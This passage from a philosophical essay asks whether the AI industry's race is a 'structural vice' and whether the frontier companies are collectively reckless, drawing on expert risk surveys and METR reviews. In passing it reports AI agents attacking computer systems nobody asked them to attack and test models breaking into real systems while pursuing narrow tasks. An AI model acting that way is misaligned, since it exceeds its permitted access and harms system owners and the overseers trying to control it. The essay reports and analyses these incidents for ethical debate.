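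The doped sport may not be corrupt by Mitchell's standard, because its rules forbid doping and he distinguishes a corrupt institution from one that people have corrupted. He says that cheating may have corrupted the 2012 London Olympics to some extent, but did not make the Games corrupt. He would also count unwritten rules, so the sport would be corrupt if its officials tolerated the drug because broken records sold tickets. But his standard seems too lenient, because the sport would have no vice if its officials were honest and couldn't catch anyone, even though every athlete had to cheat.

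How to judge the AI race depends on why its rules have survived. Some safety policies let a company relax its safeguards when a rival is less careful. If these clauses remain because they protect revenue, private gain is sustaining rules whose declared purpose is safety. If they remain because managers sincerely believe that one company's restraint is futile, the clauses may be unwise but not corrupt. The same question arises about weak laws that companies may have lobbied to keep weak.

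The original argument was supposed to show that the AI industry could have a vice even if no company did. Even if the rules were corrupt, that would not help the argument much. Mitchell agrees with the philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti that an institution can't be corrupt unless someone in it has acted corruptly, so a critic would have to find culprits to show that the industry was corrupt.

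### Why only agents might have vices

On the strictest view, none of these systems can have a vice, because a vice requires motives and an ability to respond to reasons, and only agents have these. John Paul II held a similar view about sin, stating that a structure "is not in itself the subject of moral acts" (quoted in Estlund 2020, *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*). Finn also thinks structures themselves cannot sin, which is why he speaks of "sinful social structures".

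Estlund raises two problems for anyone who disagrees. The first is explaining how something can be wrong if there are no culprits. The second is that a hurricane could leave people in the same situation as a bad housing market, and nobody can reasonably resent a hurricane. The situation alone therefore can't justify resentment. The justification has to come from how the situation arose, and the obvious candidate is that people did wrong.

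Collins, in *Rage Against the Machine*, replies that a structure is more than the situation it creates for people. It consists of people in relation to one another, as a machine consists of connected parts, and can outlast any of those people. Unlike a hurricane, it exists only because people keep acting in certain ways. Collins therefore thinks we can be angry at a structure and express that anger to the people in it. Anger at patriarchy, for example, need not accuse every man, but it may help men who hear it understand their own part better, which she thinks serves the purpose of blame.

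She adds that readers who still reject resentment might accept disapproval or contempt. These attitudes are responses to bad character, and structures contain cultures and practices that "look an awful lot like characters".

Collins's reply distinguishes structures from hurricanes, but less clearly from rush hour. Rush hour also consists of people, continues as individual drivers come and go, and is recreated by their choices every morning. Anger at it might persuade some drivers to take the bus. Collins could answer that rush hour involves few relations of power, but then being made up of agents is not enough to make something a proper target of anger. Anger at a system could also improve the people who hear it even if the system has no character.

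The strict view also has a difficulty. If only agents have vices, we need another word for what is wrong with a sport whose athletes dope only because the others do. In a different sport, the athletes might dope because they enjoy winning easily, and would do so whatever anyone else did. They may deserve more blame, but replacing all of them with honest people could cure their sport. In the first sport, the honest replacements would soon face the same choice and probably start doping too.

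The table shows whether each system has a vice under each definition.

| | Reliably bad results | Trains and rewards vice | Rules serve a bad end | Only agents have vices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Yes, if storms recur and the definition covers nature | No | No | No |
| Traffic jam | Yes, if it happens every day | Slightly | No | No |
| Bank run | Only if the banking system keeps having them | No | Only if private gain keeps the system fragile | No |
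| Doped sport | Yes | Yes | Only if someone keeps doping going for gain | No |
| AI race | Yes, if the expected harm outweighs the benefit | Perhaps | Only if private gain keeps the rules weak | No |

### Private virtues and public harm

In *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), Bernard Mandeville compared an economy to a beehive that prospers because every bee is selfish. He summed this up as private vices producing public benefits. Some philosophers now use the term "Mandevillian morality" for cases where people's lasting vices reliably make their group behave well. For instance, a spiteful person who enjoys punishing rule-breakers may keep a group of milder people honest.

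In the AI race, good traits seem to produce a public danger. Church Life Journal's *Racial Inequality Does Not Require Prejudice* makes a similar point, that people can create harm out of otherwise good actions or attitudes. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety as a reason for starting their companies, and each new company added a competitor. Hard work, loyalty to colleagues and a wish to cure diseases also help a company move faster. The same traits might do little harm if there were no rivals to alarm.

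The AI race only partly reverses Mandeville's fable. His bees really are selfish, so an exact reversal would need companies that really were virtuous. But ambition and greed also drive the race, and not every company can justify its part in it. Under competition, companies' good and bad traits both lead them to move faster.

Even an exact reversal of Mandeville's case would not prove that the industry has a vice. His selfish bees make their hive prosperous, but prosperity is not a virtue, as generosity is. Similarly, conscientious companies can make an industry dangerous without giving it a vice. Someone who thinks that individual vices can add up to a real group virtue can avoid this problem by considering only groups with aims of their own, but the AI industry has no such aims.

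### Does structure or character explain the race?

Some philosophers doubt that character explains much of what people do. *Socio-structural explanations can support, rather than undermine, vice epistemology* (Masakayan, 2025) discusses this challenge to the study of intellectual vices, the traits and habits that get in the way of knowledge. In its extreme form, the challenge is that studying these vices is useless because people's social surroundings explain their errors much better than their characters do.

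Finn's example of American elections shows why this is plausible. A party that controls the district boundaries can pack its opponents into a few districts and give itself comfortable majorities in the others. Suppose there are ten districts with equal numbers of voters, and the party gets 55% of the vote in seven and 30% in the other three. It wins seven seats with only 47.5% of the total vote. Different boundaries could have given the other party a majority with the same voters and the same opinions, so the voters' characters don't explain the result.

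If any company in OpenAI's position would hurry, OpenAI's character explains little about why it hurries. That seems to support ascribing the vice to the industry instead, but if incentives explain everything, calling the hurry a vice adds nothing to a list of those incentives.

Masakayan replies that the two kinds of explanation can support each other, and recommends looking at each situation to see how much character and surroundings each contribute. In *Bias, Structure, and Injustice*, Zheng takes a similar position against the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who argues that social structures explain inequality better than individuals' attitudes do. Zheng thinks questions about individual responsibility and bias remain important to dealing with structural injustice.

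Character and structure could reinforce each other in the AI race. Companies that fear losing ground may promote leaders who are comfortable with speed, and those leaders then set a pace that rivals feel they have to match. The structure of the race also makes some choices harder, and character helps explain which companies still make them. For example, Anthropic delayed its pretraining, and no rival under similar pressure publicly did the same. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players with the same payoffs made different choices.

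Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, wrote that structures are "consequences more than causes" of human action. Finn answers that they are surely both. A critic can accept this and still say that the race would survive a change of leaders, as long as new leaders of ordinary character would face the same choices and mostly make them the same way.

### What "structural vice" adds to "collective action problem"

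In a collective action problem, everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each has a reason not to. The two-company race in which both go Fast fits this description, so the term "structural vice" is worth using only if it adds something to it.

One mark of a structural vice is that it persists when the people in the system are replaced. Collins discusses an example of Estlund's in which a patient will die unless one surgeon cuts him open and another stitches him up. Both are unwilling because they are racist and the patient is Black, so each can say that there is no point in acting alone. Two surgeons who were not racist would save him. If the hospital instead punished anyone who started an operation that a colleague might not finish, replacement surgeons would hesitate too. The failure to cooperate would then belong to the hospital's arrangements rather than to the particular surgeons.

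The word "vice" also draws attention to how a situation changes people's characters. A collective action problem that lasts an afternoon probably won't change the people caught in it, but after ten years in the doped sport, an athlete may find it hard to imagine competing honestly and may keep cheating even after better tests have removed the need.

The most important addition is that the system does not respond to reasons that people already know. When the radio reports a traffic jam, some drivers take another route and the jam eases. But in the doped sport, an athlete's death from the drug may frighten the others without changing anything, because anyone who stops alone will still lose. Likewise, in the two-company example, news that a disaster would do outsiders far more harm would not change either company's best reply.

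These additions suggest a better definition. A system has a structural vice if:

- the choices of the agents in it keep reproducing a seriously harmful or dangerous pattern;
- the pattern survives when individual agents are replaced; and
- the way the system is arranged keeps the reasons against the pattern, which the agents know, from changing what they do together.

Damage to people's characters makes a structural vice worse and harder to cure, but the definition doesn't require it. The definition therefore applies even to an industry of morally excellent people whom competition forces to hurry.

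A storm has no structural vice because no agents produce it, and a single traffic jam or bank run doesn't last long enough to have one. Ordinary rush hour lasts, but the harm it does is usually modest and falls largely on the drivers themselves. If a city's traffic had been poisoning children for years, and everyone knew this but had no practical way to stop driving, the traffic system would have a structural vice, and it doesn't seem absurd to say so. The doped sport has one too, even if its officials are honest.

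The AI race has a structural vice only if it is insensitive enough to what people know about the danger. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay show that it is not completely insensitive. But Anthropic's voluntary waiting period was much shorter than the one Amodei proposed writing into law. Competition would produce such a gap if it weakened the effect of reasons that a company already accepts, though there are other explanations. If stronger evidence of danger led to much longer delays across the industry, the case for a structural vice would weaken.

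Someone who thinks that only agents have vices will object that a system, like a stone, can't fail to respond to reasons if it never had the ability to respond. The doped sport differs from a stone because it contains hundreds of people who understand the reasons and would act on them together if they could. Its insensitivity is the missing connection between what these people understand and what they do. This is a real fault in the arrangement, but the sport itself can't deserve blame for it because the sport never decided anything.

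### Whether the word is only a metaphor

Daly himself has become more cautious about the word. In 2010 he wrote that structures are analogous to moral agents and so have a certain moral character. In *Omelas and the Structures of Sin*, Dhingra reviews Daly's later book, *The Structures of Virtue and Vice* (2021), and quotes him as saying that structures can only be "metaphorically virtuous or vicious". John Paul II was similarly careful when he wrote that the moral conscience of society is responsible "in a way".

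However, a word can have a secondary sense that is still literal. Aristotle pointed out that we call a person healthy for being in good health, and a diet healthy for helping to keep people in good health. A doctor who calls a diet unhealthy is speaking literally, but doesn't mean that the diet is ill. In the same way, a structure can be vicious because it makes people vicious.

Insensitivity to known reasons is a closer parallel because it resembles a person's vice instead of merely causing one, but the resemblance has limits. When we learn that a person has a vice, we expect them to behave badly again, and we are careful about what we trust them with. Both responses make just as much sense for an industry with a structural vice. We may also try to reason with the person, hope that they will feel remorse, or punish them, but these responses make sense only for the companies and people in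 an industry.

There are more neutral terms than "vice". Brey (2014) suggests that technological artifacts can be "moral factors" without being moral agents. This term avoids implying that they have minds, but it could also cover a speed bump that saves lives. Grey and Segerie's term "risk amplifier" conveys that the AI race is dangerous, but not that it continues even though the people in it know this. Someone who dislikes the word "vice" could call the race a collective action problem that persists even though participants know the reasons to correct it, which is longer but means the same thing.

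Premise 4 therefore needs a weaker form. A system has a structural vice, in an extended sense, if it stably prevents a seriously dangerous pattern from changing in response to known reasons. This justifies criticising and changing the system's arrangements, but not blaming the system as if it were a person.

### Whether it lets people off

John Paul II feared that talk of social sin could weaken or even destroy the idea of personal sin. Benedict XVI wrote that we must call individuals to account, not the instruments they use. An executive in the AI race could likewise use the idea of structural vice as an excuse, saying that the system is at fault and he merely works in it.

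In *Structural Responsibility*, Marin argues against the view behind this excuse, that structures mainly hold people back and so change can come only from outside. She thinks structures also give actions their social meaning. In a race, for example, an expensive delay can show rivals that a company is serious about slowing down, whereas the same delay by a company with no rivals would look like an ordinary scheduling decision.

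Mitchell argues that an official who follows the rules of a corrupt institution can be innocent if she would also have followed honest rules. Similarly, a company that moves fast under weak rules has a better defence if it would accept strict ones.

In *Moral Criticism and Structural Injustice*, Zheng distinguishes summative criticism, which judges how well someone has done, from formative criticism, which aims only to help them do better. A teacher does the first by grading an essay and the second by commenting on a draft. The people who run an AI company may deserve both kinds of criticism for the race. An engineer there may not deserve to be judged badly for it, but we can still tell her what she could do differently.

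Anyone who finds a structural vice should keep looking for culprits. Estlund points out that Young clears the people closest to Sandy, such as her landlord, but leaves readers wondering about political officials, voters and people who neglected to vote. In the AI race, the search would have to include investors and legislators as well as executives.

Daly's example shows how a person can take part in a bad structure without simply giving in to it. Professor Doe, an environmental ethicist, must fly to several conferences a year to have a good chance of a permanent job. Daly thinks Doe may keep flying if he also works to change the system, and that he should keep cycling and eating vegetarian food for the sake of his character. Dhingra finds the case too tidy, because a real Doe might become self-righteous as his career advanced.

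An AI company that keeps racing while it campaigns for a slower pace is in a similar position. But Doe's flights barely affect the climate, while a leading company's speed influences how fast all its rivals go. The company therefore has to give up much more than Doe before it can use the same defence.

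## Does the industry's fault count as recklessness?

The AI race can have a structural vice only if it is seriously dangerous and the people in it know that. Premise 2 adds that the companies together knowingly impose a serious risk without adequate justification. To call this recklessness, a critic has to show that the danger is substantial, that the companies know about it and disregard it, and that the benefits of haste don't justify it. An industry can't know or disregard anything the way a person does, so these have to be claims about what the companies know and what they do together.

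### What the companies know

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it too, which the mathematician Klainerman (2026) finds paradoxical in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

Some of their later warnings are much more specific. Amodei changed his mind about speed partly because of the security incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Someone who publishes a forecast like that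 can't later claim that he was unaware of the danger.

The evidence is thinner for some of the other companies. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Meta joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. A leader who sincerely thought the danger was imaginary would not be reckless, but he might be negligent if he had never looked into it.

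It is harder to say whether the industry as a whole knows about the danger. Suppose three flatmates have each heard the carbon monoxide alarm. They all know about the danger, but each may think the others haven't noticed. If they discuss it, each also knows that the others know, and none of them can later claim that the others seemed unconcerned. Now suppose there is no alarm, but one flatmate knows that the boiler gives off carbon monoxide and another knows that the vent is blocked. Together they have all the facts, but none of them knows that the flat is deadly.

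The companies have openly discussed the danger of AI in general. Their leaders have signed statements and endorsed each other's calls for a slower pace, so each knows that the others see a danger. This is as close as a group without a shared mind can get to knowing something, and it is enough for premise 2.

AI companies all know that the danger exists, but competition can keep them from knowing how large it is. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, since publishing the evidence might have made the race worse. But it also means that rivals can't combine what Anthropic has learned with what they have learned themselves. If five companies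 each have one strange incident, each may dismiss its own as a fluke, while anyone who saw all five would be alarmed.

### How large the risk is

No percentage makes a risk substantial in every case. A 1% chance that a firework fails to go off doesn't matter, but a 1% chance that an aeroplane crashes on its next flight would ground it.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts how likely each AI risk within their expertise was to cause a catastrophe by late 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The study used the Delphi method, with three rounds in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own.

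One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states in an AI race release unsafe systems because they are in a hurry. The experts gave it an average chance of 16.6% if companies and governments took no further precautions. They also made a second estimate, which assumed that both made practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives their averages for competitive dynamics and three other risks they rated among the most severe, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

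| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

Competitive dynamics is the only one of the four whose expected chance falls by more than half. This may mean the experts think racing is unusually easy to reduce, but they may also have imagined different precautions, because the researchers described them only briefly.

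These figures are much less precise than they look. The intervals show only how uncertain the panel's average is, and a panel can agree closely and still be wrong. People who volunteer to spend three rounds rating the dangers of AI may also worry about them more than most of their colleagues do. A cyberattack that cost $101 billion would count as a catastrophe, though it would be far less severe than human extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that in forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

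Estimates of extinction itself vary even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median was about 50%, which mostly reflects who attends such events.

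Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Saeri and colleagues cite, estimated the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the 2023 survey question, and their median answer was 10%. The models agreed with one another far more than human experts do, but they probably learned from many of the same texts, so their agreement is weak evidence.

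Experts also have no track record of predicting this kind of event, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. In one 2025 survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. Klainerman recounts that the following year OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes. This is a reason not to treat low estimates as the cautious ones, though it doesn't show that the gloomiest experts are right about extinction.

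Judgements about particular models have been more reassuring. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. By August, Anthropic had raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

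In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They worked only from the company's internal version of its report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. In November, METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

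These findings are compatible with the much higher estimates from surveys, because the findings concern only models that already exist. The race brings later, more capable models sooner. If today's models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, the companies are removing that protection as fast as they can. A company could therefore be right to release its current model and still be reckless in how fast it builds the next few.

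### If the danger is overstated

Some well-informed people think the worst fears are misplaced. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can absorb it, which leaves time to notice problems and respond. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

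Narayanan and Kapoor keep this view in their most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI a transformative technology, but expect the pace of social transformation to be limited more by human and organisational change than by AI's capabilities. They want many kinds of defence, centred on society's resilience, with alignment as only one part. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. If they are right, the race is less dangerous than many people in the industry think, and stopping it by force could be a mistake.

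But they make an exception for AI that improves itself without human help, which the frontier companies are now trying to build. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity such as this. He doesn't think it is close. He argues that handing tasks to AI is not the same as making faster progress, and that faster progress is not the same as an intelligence explosion. In a separate note, however, he writes that people stay in control because they are still a bottleneck in the process, and that they could lose control if AI improved itself in a fully closed loop. He thinks such a loop is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

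Klainerman is more sceptical still. He compares self-improving AI to the attempt to create life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another. AI can likewise improve parts of the process that produces it, but only under human direction. His comparison is a good reason not to assume that the last step will be easy. It is less reassuring about the next few years, because METR estimates that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress. The danger could grow considerably even if humans kept directing the work.

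The sceptics and the companies disagree much more about whether the loop is close to closing than about whether closing it would be dangerous. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that pioneers of AI and people with impressive forecasting records take rapid self-improvement seriously. They may be wrong, but a company needs a strong argument before it can dismiss a danger that such people take seriously.

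Even if the sceptics are completely right, some people in the industry would still be open to blame. Suppose a man spins the cylinder of a revolver, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, believing that one chamber in six is loaded. If the gun was empty all along, he put nobody in danger, but he has shown that he is willing to risk killing someone. An executive who sincerely puts the chance of extinction at 10% and hurries anyway would be in a similar position if the real chance turned out to be zero. Premise 2 would be false, because the industry would not have imposed a serious risk, but the executive's willingness to take that risk would still reflect badly on them.

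### What the benefits can justify

The companies' best defence is that speed saves lives. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Anyone who has lost a parent that way has reason to resent a year's delay. Faster economic growth could also lift people out of poverty, and Rendall and colleagues, who oppose an AI race, accept that growth might ease tensions between countries.

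A rough calculation shows how much risk this could justify. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that powerful AI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then mean 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all eight billion people alive today, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Counting future generations would make the threshold far lower.

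At a 10% chance of extinction, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it removes more than about one twenty-seventh of the danger. Amodei believes that a year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, so on his own view the delay is clearly worth it if the whole industry slows down. At a 0.1% chance, even a delay that removed all the danger would not be worth 30 million lives. People who agree about the value of medicine may therefore disagree about whether haste is justified only because they estimate the danger differently.

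The sceptics' view also weakens the case for haste. If hospitals, regulators and factories limit how quickly AI can change the world, they also limit how quickly it can cure diseases. A new drug still has to go through trials, so a model that arrives six months earlier may bring the drug forward by much less than six months. A company can't consistently promise that AI will transform medicine within a few years and also argue, as the sceptics do, that change will be too slow to be dangerous.

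As the discussion of the replacement argument showed, the need to stay ahead of authoritarian states justifies some speed for American companies as a group, but not a race between them.

Even when the expected benefits outweigh the risk, someone with the right to accept the risk must agree to it. A surgeon who expects a dangerous operation to work still needs the patient's consent. People also have different reasons for taking the risk. A man of seventy with incurable cancer might sensibly accept a much faster pace of AI development than the parents of a healthy baby would, and we can't decide whose preference should prevail by adding up lives.

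Nobody could build a road or an airport if everyone had to consent to the risks. Public authorities instead accept risks on people's behalf and hold someone responsible for keeping them low. Saeri and colleagues note that passengers are the most exposed when aircraft are unsafe, while engineers and regulators have the main responsibility for preventing accidents. The experts in their study saw the same division in AI, where users and the public are the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and developers and governments are the most responsible. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability make this arrangement tolerable in aviation, but they barely exist for AI.

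For now, the companies mostly decide for themselves whether the benefits of their work justify the risks. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section of the company's August report on the benefits of its own presence at the frontier. Anthropic may have weighed those benefits honestly, but it is weighing them against a risk to other people, and it profits if it concludes that the benefits are greater. Amodei himself says that society must have a say in how the technology is used. Until it does, the companies lack the authority to accept the risk for everybody, even if they have weighed it correctly.

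### Whether safety work rebuts the charge

Frontier companies can disregard the danger even though they test their models, pay safety researchers and sometimes delay releases, because disregarding a risk doesn't require indifference to it. A driver who suspects that her brakes are failing may turn off the radio, grip the wheel and feel sick with worry, but she is still reckless if she drives down the mountain without a good reason. Her worry makes her more sympathetic than a driver who doesn't care, but it also shows that she knew about the risk.

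An argument about Anthropic in October 2026 shows why a list of precautions can't settle whether a company is reckless. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, listed conduct that he thought was hard to reconcile with the company's stated mission, including computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and the decision to drop its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Amodei replied with steps that had cost Anthropic money, such as support for California's AI safety law SB 53, strict filters against biological weapons, and a delay to its Mythos model. He thought these far outweighed Calvin's list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the sacrifices were real and expensive, but adds that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

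Mowshowitz is right that the test is whether the precautions match the risk. The Hand formula, which the American judge Learned Hand set out, makes this test more exact, though courts use it for negligence. Under the formula, someone is liable for failing to take a precaution if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A house fire is unlikely, but smoke alarm batteries cost so little, and a fire can do so much damage, that it is unreasonable not to replace them.

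The Delphi figures allow a crude version of this test. The panel estimated that practical precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 9.6 percentage points. Even if the catastrophe cost only $100 billion, the lowest financial loss that counted as one, the precautions would be worth up to $9.6 billion. That is less than 2% of the value of the computing deals on Calvin's list, all of which belong to a single company. Nobody has worked out what the precautions would cost, and the panel's estimates may be far too high. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a very large factor before the industry could say it had already done enough.

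A company that slowed down alone would fall behind, and that would cost it far more than $9.6 billion, but most of that cost disappears if all the companies slow down together.

A company can't refute the charge of recklessness against the industry by pointing to its own safety budget, although a good enough record can refute the charge against that company. Anthropic has a stronger record than a developer that publishes little and delays nothing. But METR's reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because Anthropic's models were still limited, so even Anthropic can't yet say that its precautions would be enough for the models it plans to build.

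### Negligence, greed, hubris or cowardice

Some of the industry's failures look more like negligence than recklessness, because nobody noticed them at the time. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse.

Other failures involve both negligence and conscious risk-taking. Anthropic reported in July that its models had got into real computer systems during tests because an outside contractor's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that incident and a similar one to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models. Failing to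 check the connection was negligent. Running models with known faults and no cyber safeguards was a conscious risk, and whether it was reckless depends on how good the reasons for the tests were and how well Anthropic had tried to contain the tests.

Mukherji (2025) argues in *The moral status of institutional negligence* that negligence by a powerful institution is often much worse than negligence by an individual. A professor who forgets a meeting with a student may be ill or distracted by bad news. A large institution can gather more information than any individual, has more power to change what happens, and can spread the burden of precautions over many people. It also has more control over its habits, so it is more to blame for bad ones.

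Mukherji's example of a self-driving car company fits the AI race closely. The software can't detect a certain obstacle, but the workers aren't sure they can safely say so, because fixing it would delay the launch. The managers never hear about the problem, so they don't knowingly ignore it. Mukherji still thinks the company may be to blame for a culture in which nobody could take proper care. Competition makes launch dates more important and bad news less welcome, so it can keep managers from learning about a risk they would otherwise have knowingly ignored. The company is then negligent rather than reckless, but it shouldn't get much credit for its managers' ignorance.

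Her account applies to organised institutions that can make decisions, so it covers each company but not the industry. No company can see some parts of the danger, because rivals keep their evidence secret. Nobody is therefore negligent, in her sense, about those parts, unless some company or government could have arranged for a trusted outsider to see all the evidence and failed to do so.

Greed, hubris and cowardice are possible reasons for recklessness, so they aren't alternatives to it in the same way. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would end the haste. If greed is the cause, companies would slow down once speed stopped paying. Some would, but people who care nothing for money can also race if they fear what will happen when someone else wins. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut safety because they mind a rival's success, and idealists may mind it a great deal.

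If the fault is hubris, the remedy would be better information about one's own limits. Mukherji, drawing on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, counts overestimating one's abilities among the faults of character that lead to negligence. An executive who says there is a 10% chance of disaster may well overestimate how much safer the world is with him in the lead, even though he isn't underestimating the danger. Several companies believe the world is safer with them in the lead, and most must be wrong.

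Cowardice is perhaps the least obvious candidate, but it fits rather well if the race is an assurance game, in which every company would slow down once the others did. In that case, the industry lacks a company willing to go first and risk looking foolish. A little courage would solve this, as would enough assurance that the others will follow. The word would be unfair in a true prisoner's dilemma, where a company that went first would lose ground and get nothing in return. Cowardice also fits individuals better than the industry. An engineer who keeps quiet about a failed test because she fears for her job may be cowardly, while the company that released the model is reckless if anyone in charge knew about the failure and negligent if no one did.

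Recklessness is still the best single word for the industry's conduct because it describes how the companies respond to a known danger without assuming why. A critic who calls the conduct greed has to show that the leaders have bad motives, and many leaders may not.

### What remains of premise 2

Awareness of the risk is the easiest part of recklessness to establish, at least for companies whose leaders have publicly warned about it. Each company's disregard has to be judged separately, but to show disregard by the industry as a whole, it is enough that the companies' combined precautions fall well short of those they could take if they acted together. Whether taking the risk is justified depends heavily on its size, which is disputed.

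Premise 2 should therefore be conditional. If the chance of an extreme disaster is anywhere near what many people inside the industry say it is, the companies together knowingly impose a serious risk, and they have no adequate justification for the part that comes from racing one another. If the chance is hundreds of times smaller, as some sceptics believe, the benefits of speed might justify the remaining risk of extinction, and the case against haste would rest on lesser disasters such as cyberattacks. The companies' leaders can't easily make this argument, because most of those who have given a figure have given a much higher one.

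## Who is responsible for changing the structure

Even if everyone agreed on how much blame each AI company deserved, the race would continue, and someone would still have to address it. Iris Marion Young thought that finding who is at fault and deciding who should change a structure were separate tasks, and that our usual idea of responsibility suits only the first.

### Liability and social connection

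Young called the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. People who use it identify whose action caused a harm, check that the person acted freely and knew enough, and then assign blame or compensation. A court that finds a driver liable for knocking down a cyclist requires nothing of other road users. The model also depends on the assumption that things were acceptable until somebody did something wrong.

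In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2006) proposed a social connection model of responsibility to go alongside the liability model. Under this model, everyone whose actions help to produce an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it, including people who have done nothing wrong. The purpose of this responsibility is to change what happens next. People can meet it only by acting with others, since nobody can change a structure alone. Himmelreich and Lim accept this model for AI, and hold that every organisation has some responsibility to address structural injustice, even injustice it didn't cause.

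Young's main example was clothing made in sweatshops. A factory owner who locks the fire exits is liable for the deaths in a fire. But an owner who pays his workers properly may lose his orders to a cheaper factory. The brands he supplies will blame their own rivals, and those rivals will blame shoppers who want cheap shirts.

Buddeberg (2026) explains in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that Young thought the liability model allowed people three excuses: they didn't know enough, they were working for somebody else, or they were powerless against market competition. AI executives often use the third. It may reduce their blame, but on the social connection model they should still help change the competition that they say leaves them no choice.

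### Who can do what

People who share a responsibility don't all have to do the same amount. Young suggested they consider their power over the process, the privileges they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and their collective ability, meaning whether they belong to an organised group that could act. She offered these as a guide for people with limited time and money, not as a formula for calculating each person's share.

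Company leaders have the most direct power, because they decide when to train a model, how much to spend on safety and what to lobby for. They are also privileged, and those who have made fortunes from the race can afford to lose some of the money. Their interest is divided, since they would gain both from avoiding a disaster and from winning. Their collective ability is unusually high because there are so few of them. The clothing industry has thousands of factories and brands, whereas the heads of the leading American AI companies could fit around one table. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes many of them sitting at one table in the White House in September 2026.

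A company can usually replace one engineer who refuses to skip a safety test, but not several hundred at once. Employees can easily talk to one another, and they know things that outsiders don't. They also risk less than a garment worker who may be unable to feed her children if she protests. In a signed statement, more than a thousand of them have asked for ways to slow down. Signing is a small step, but they could also agree on when they would stop work, for example if their company broke its own waiting period.

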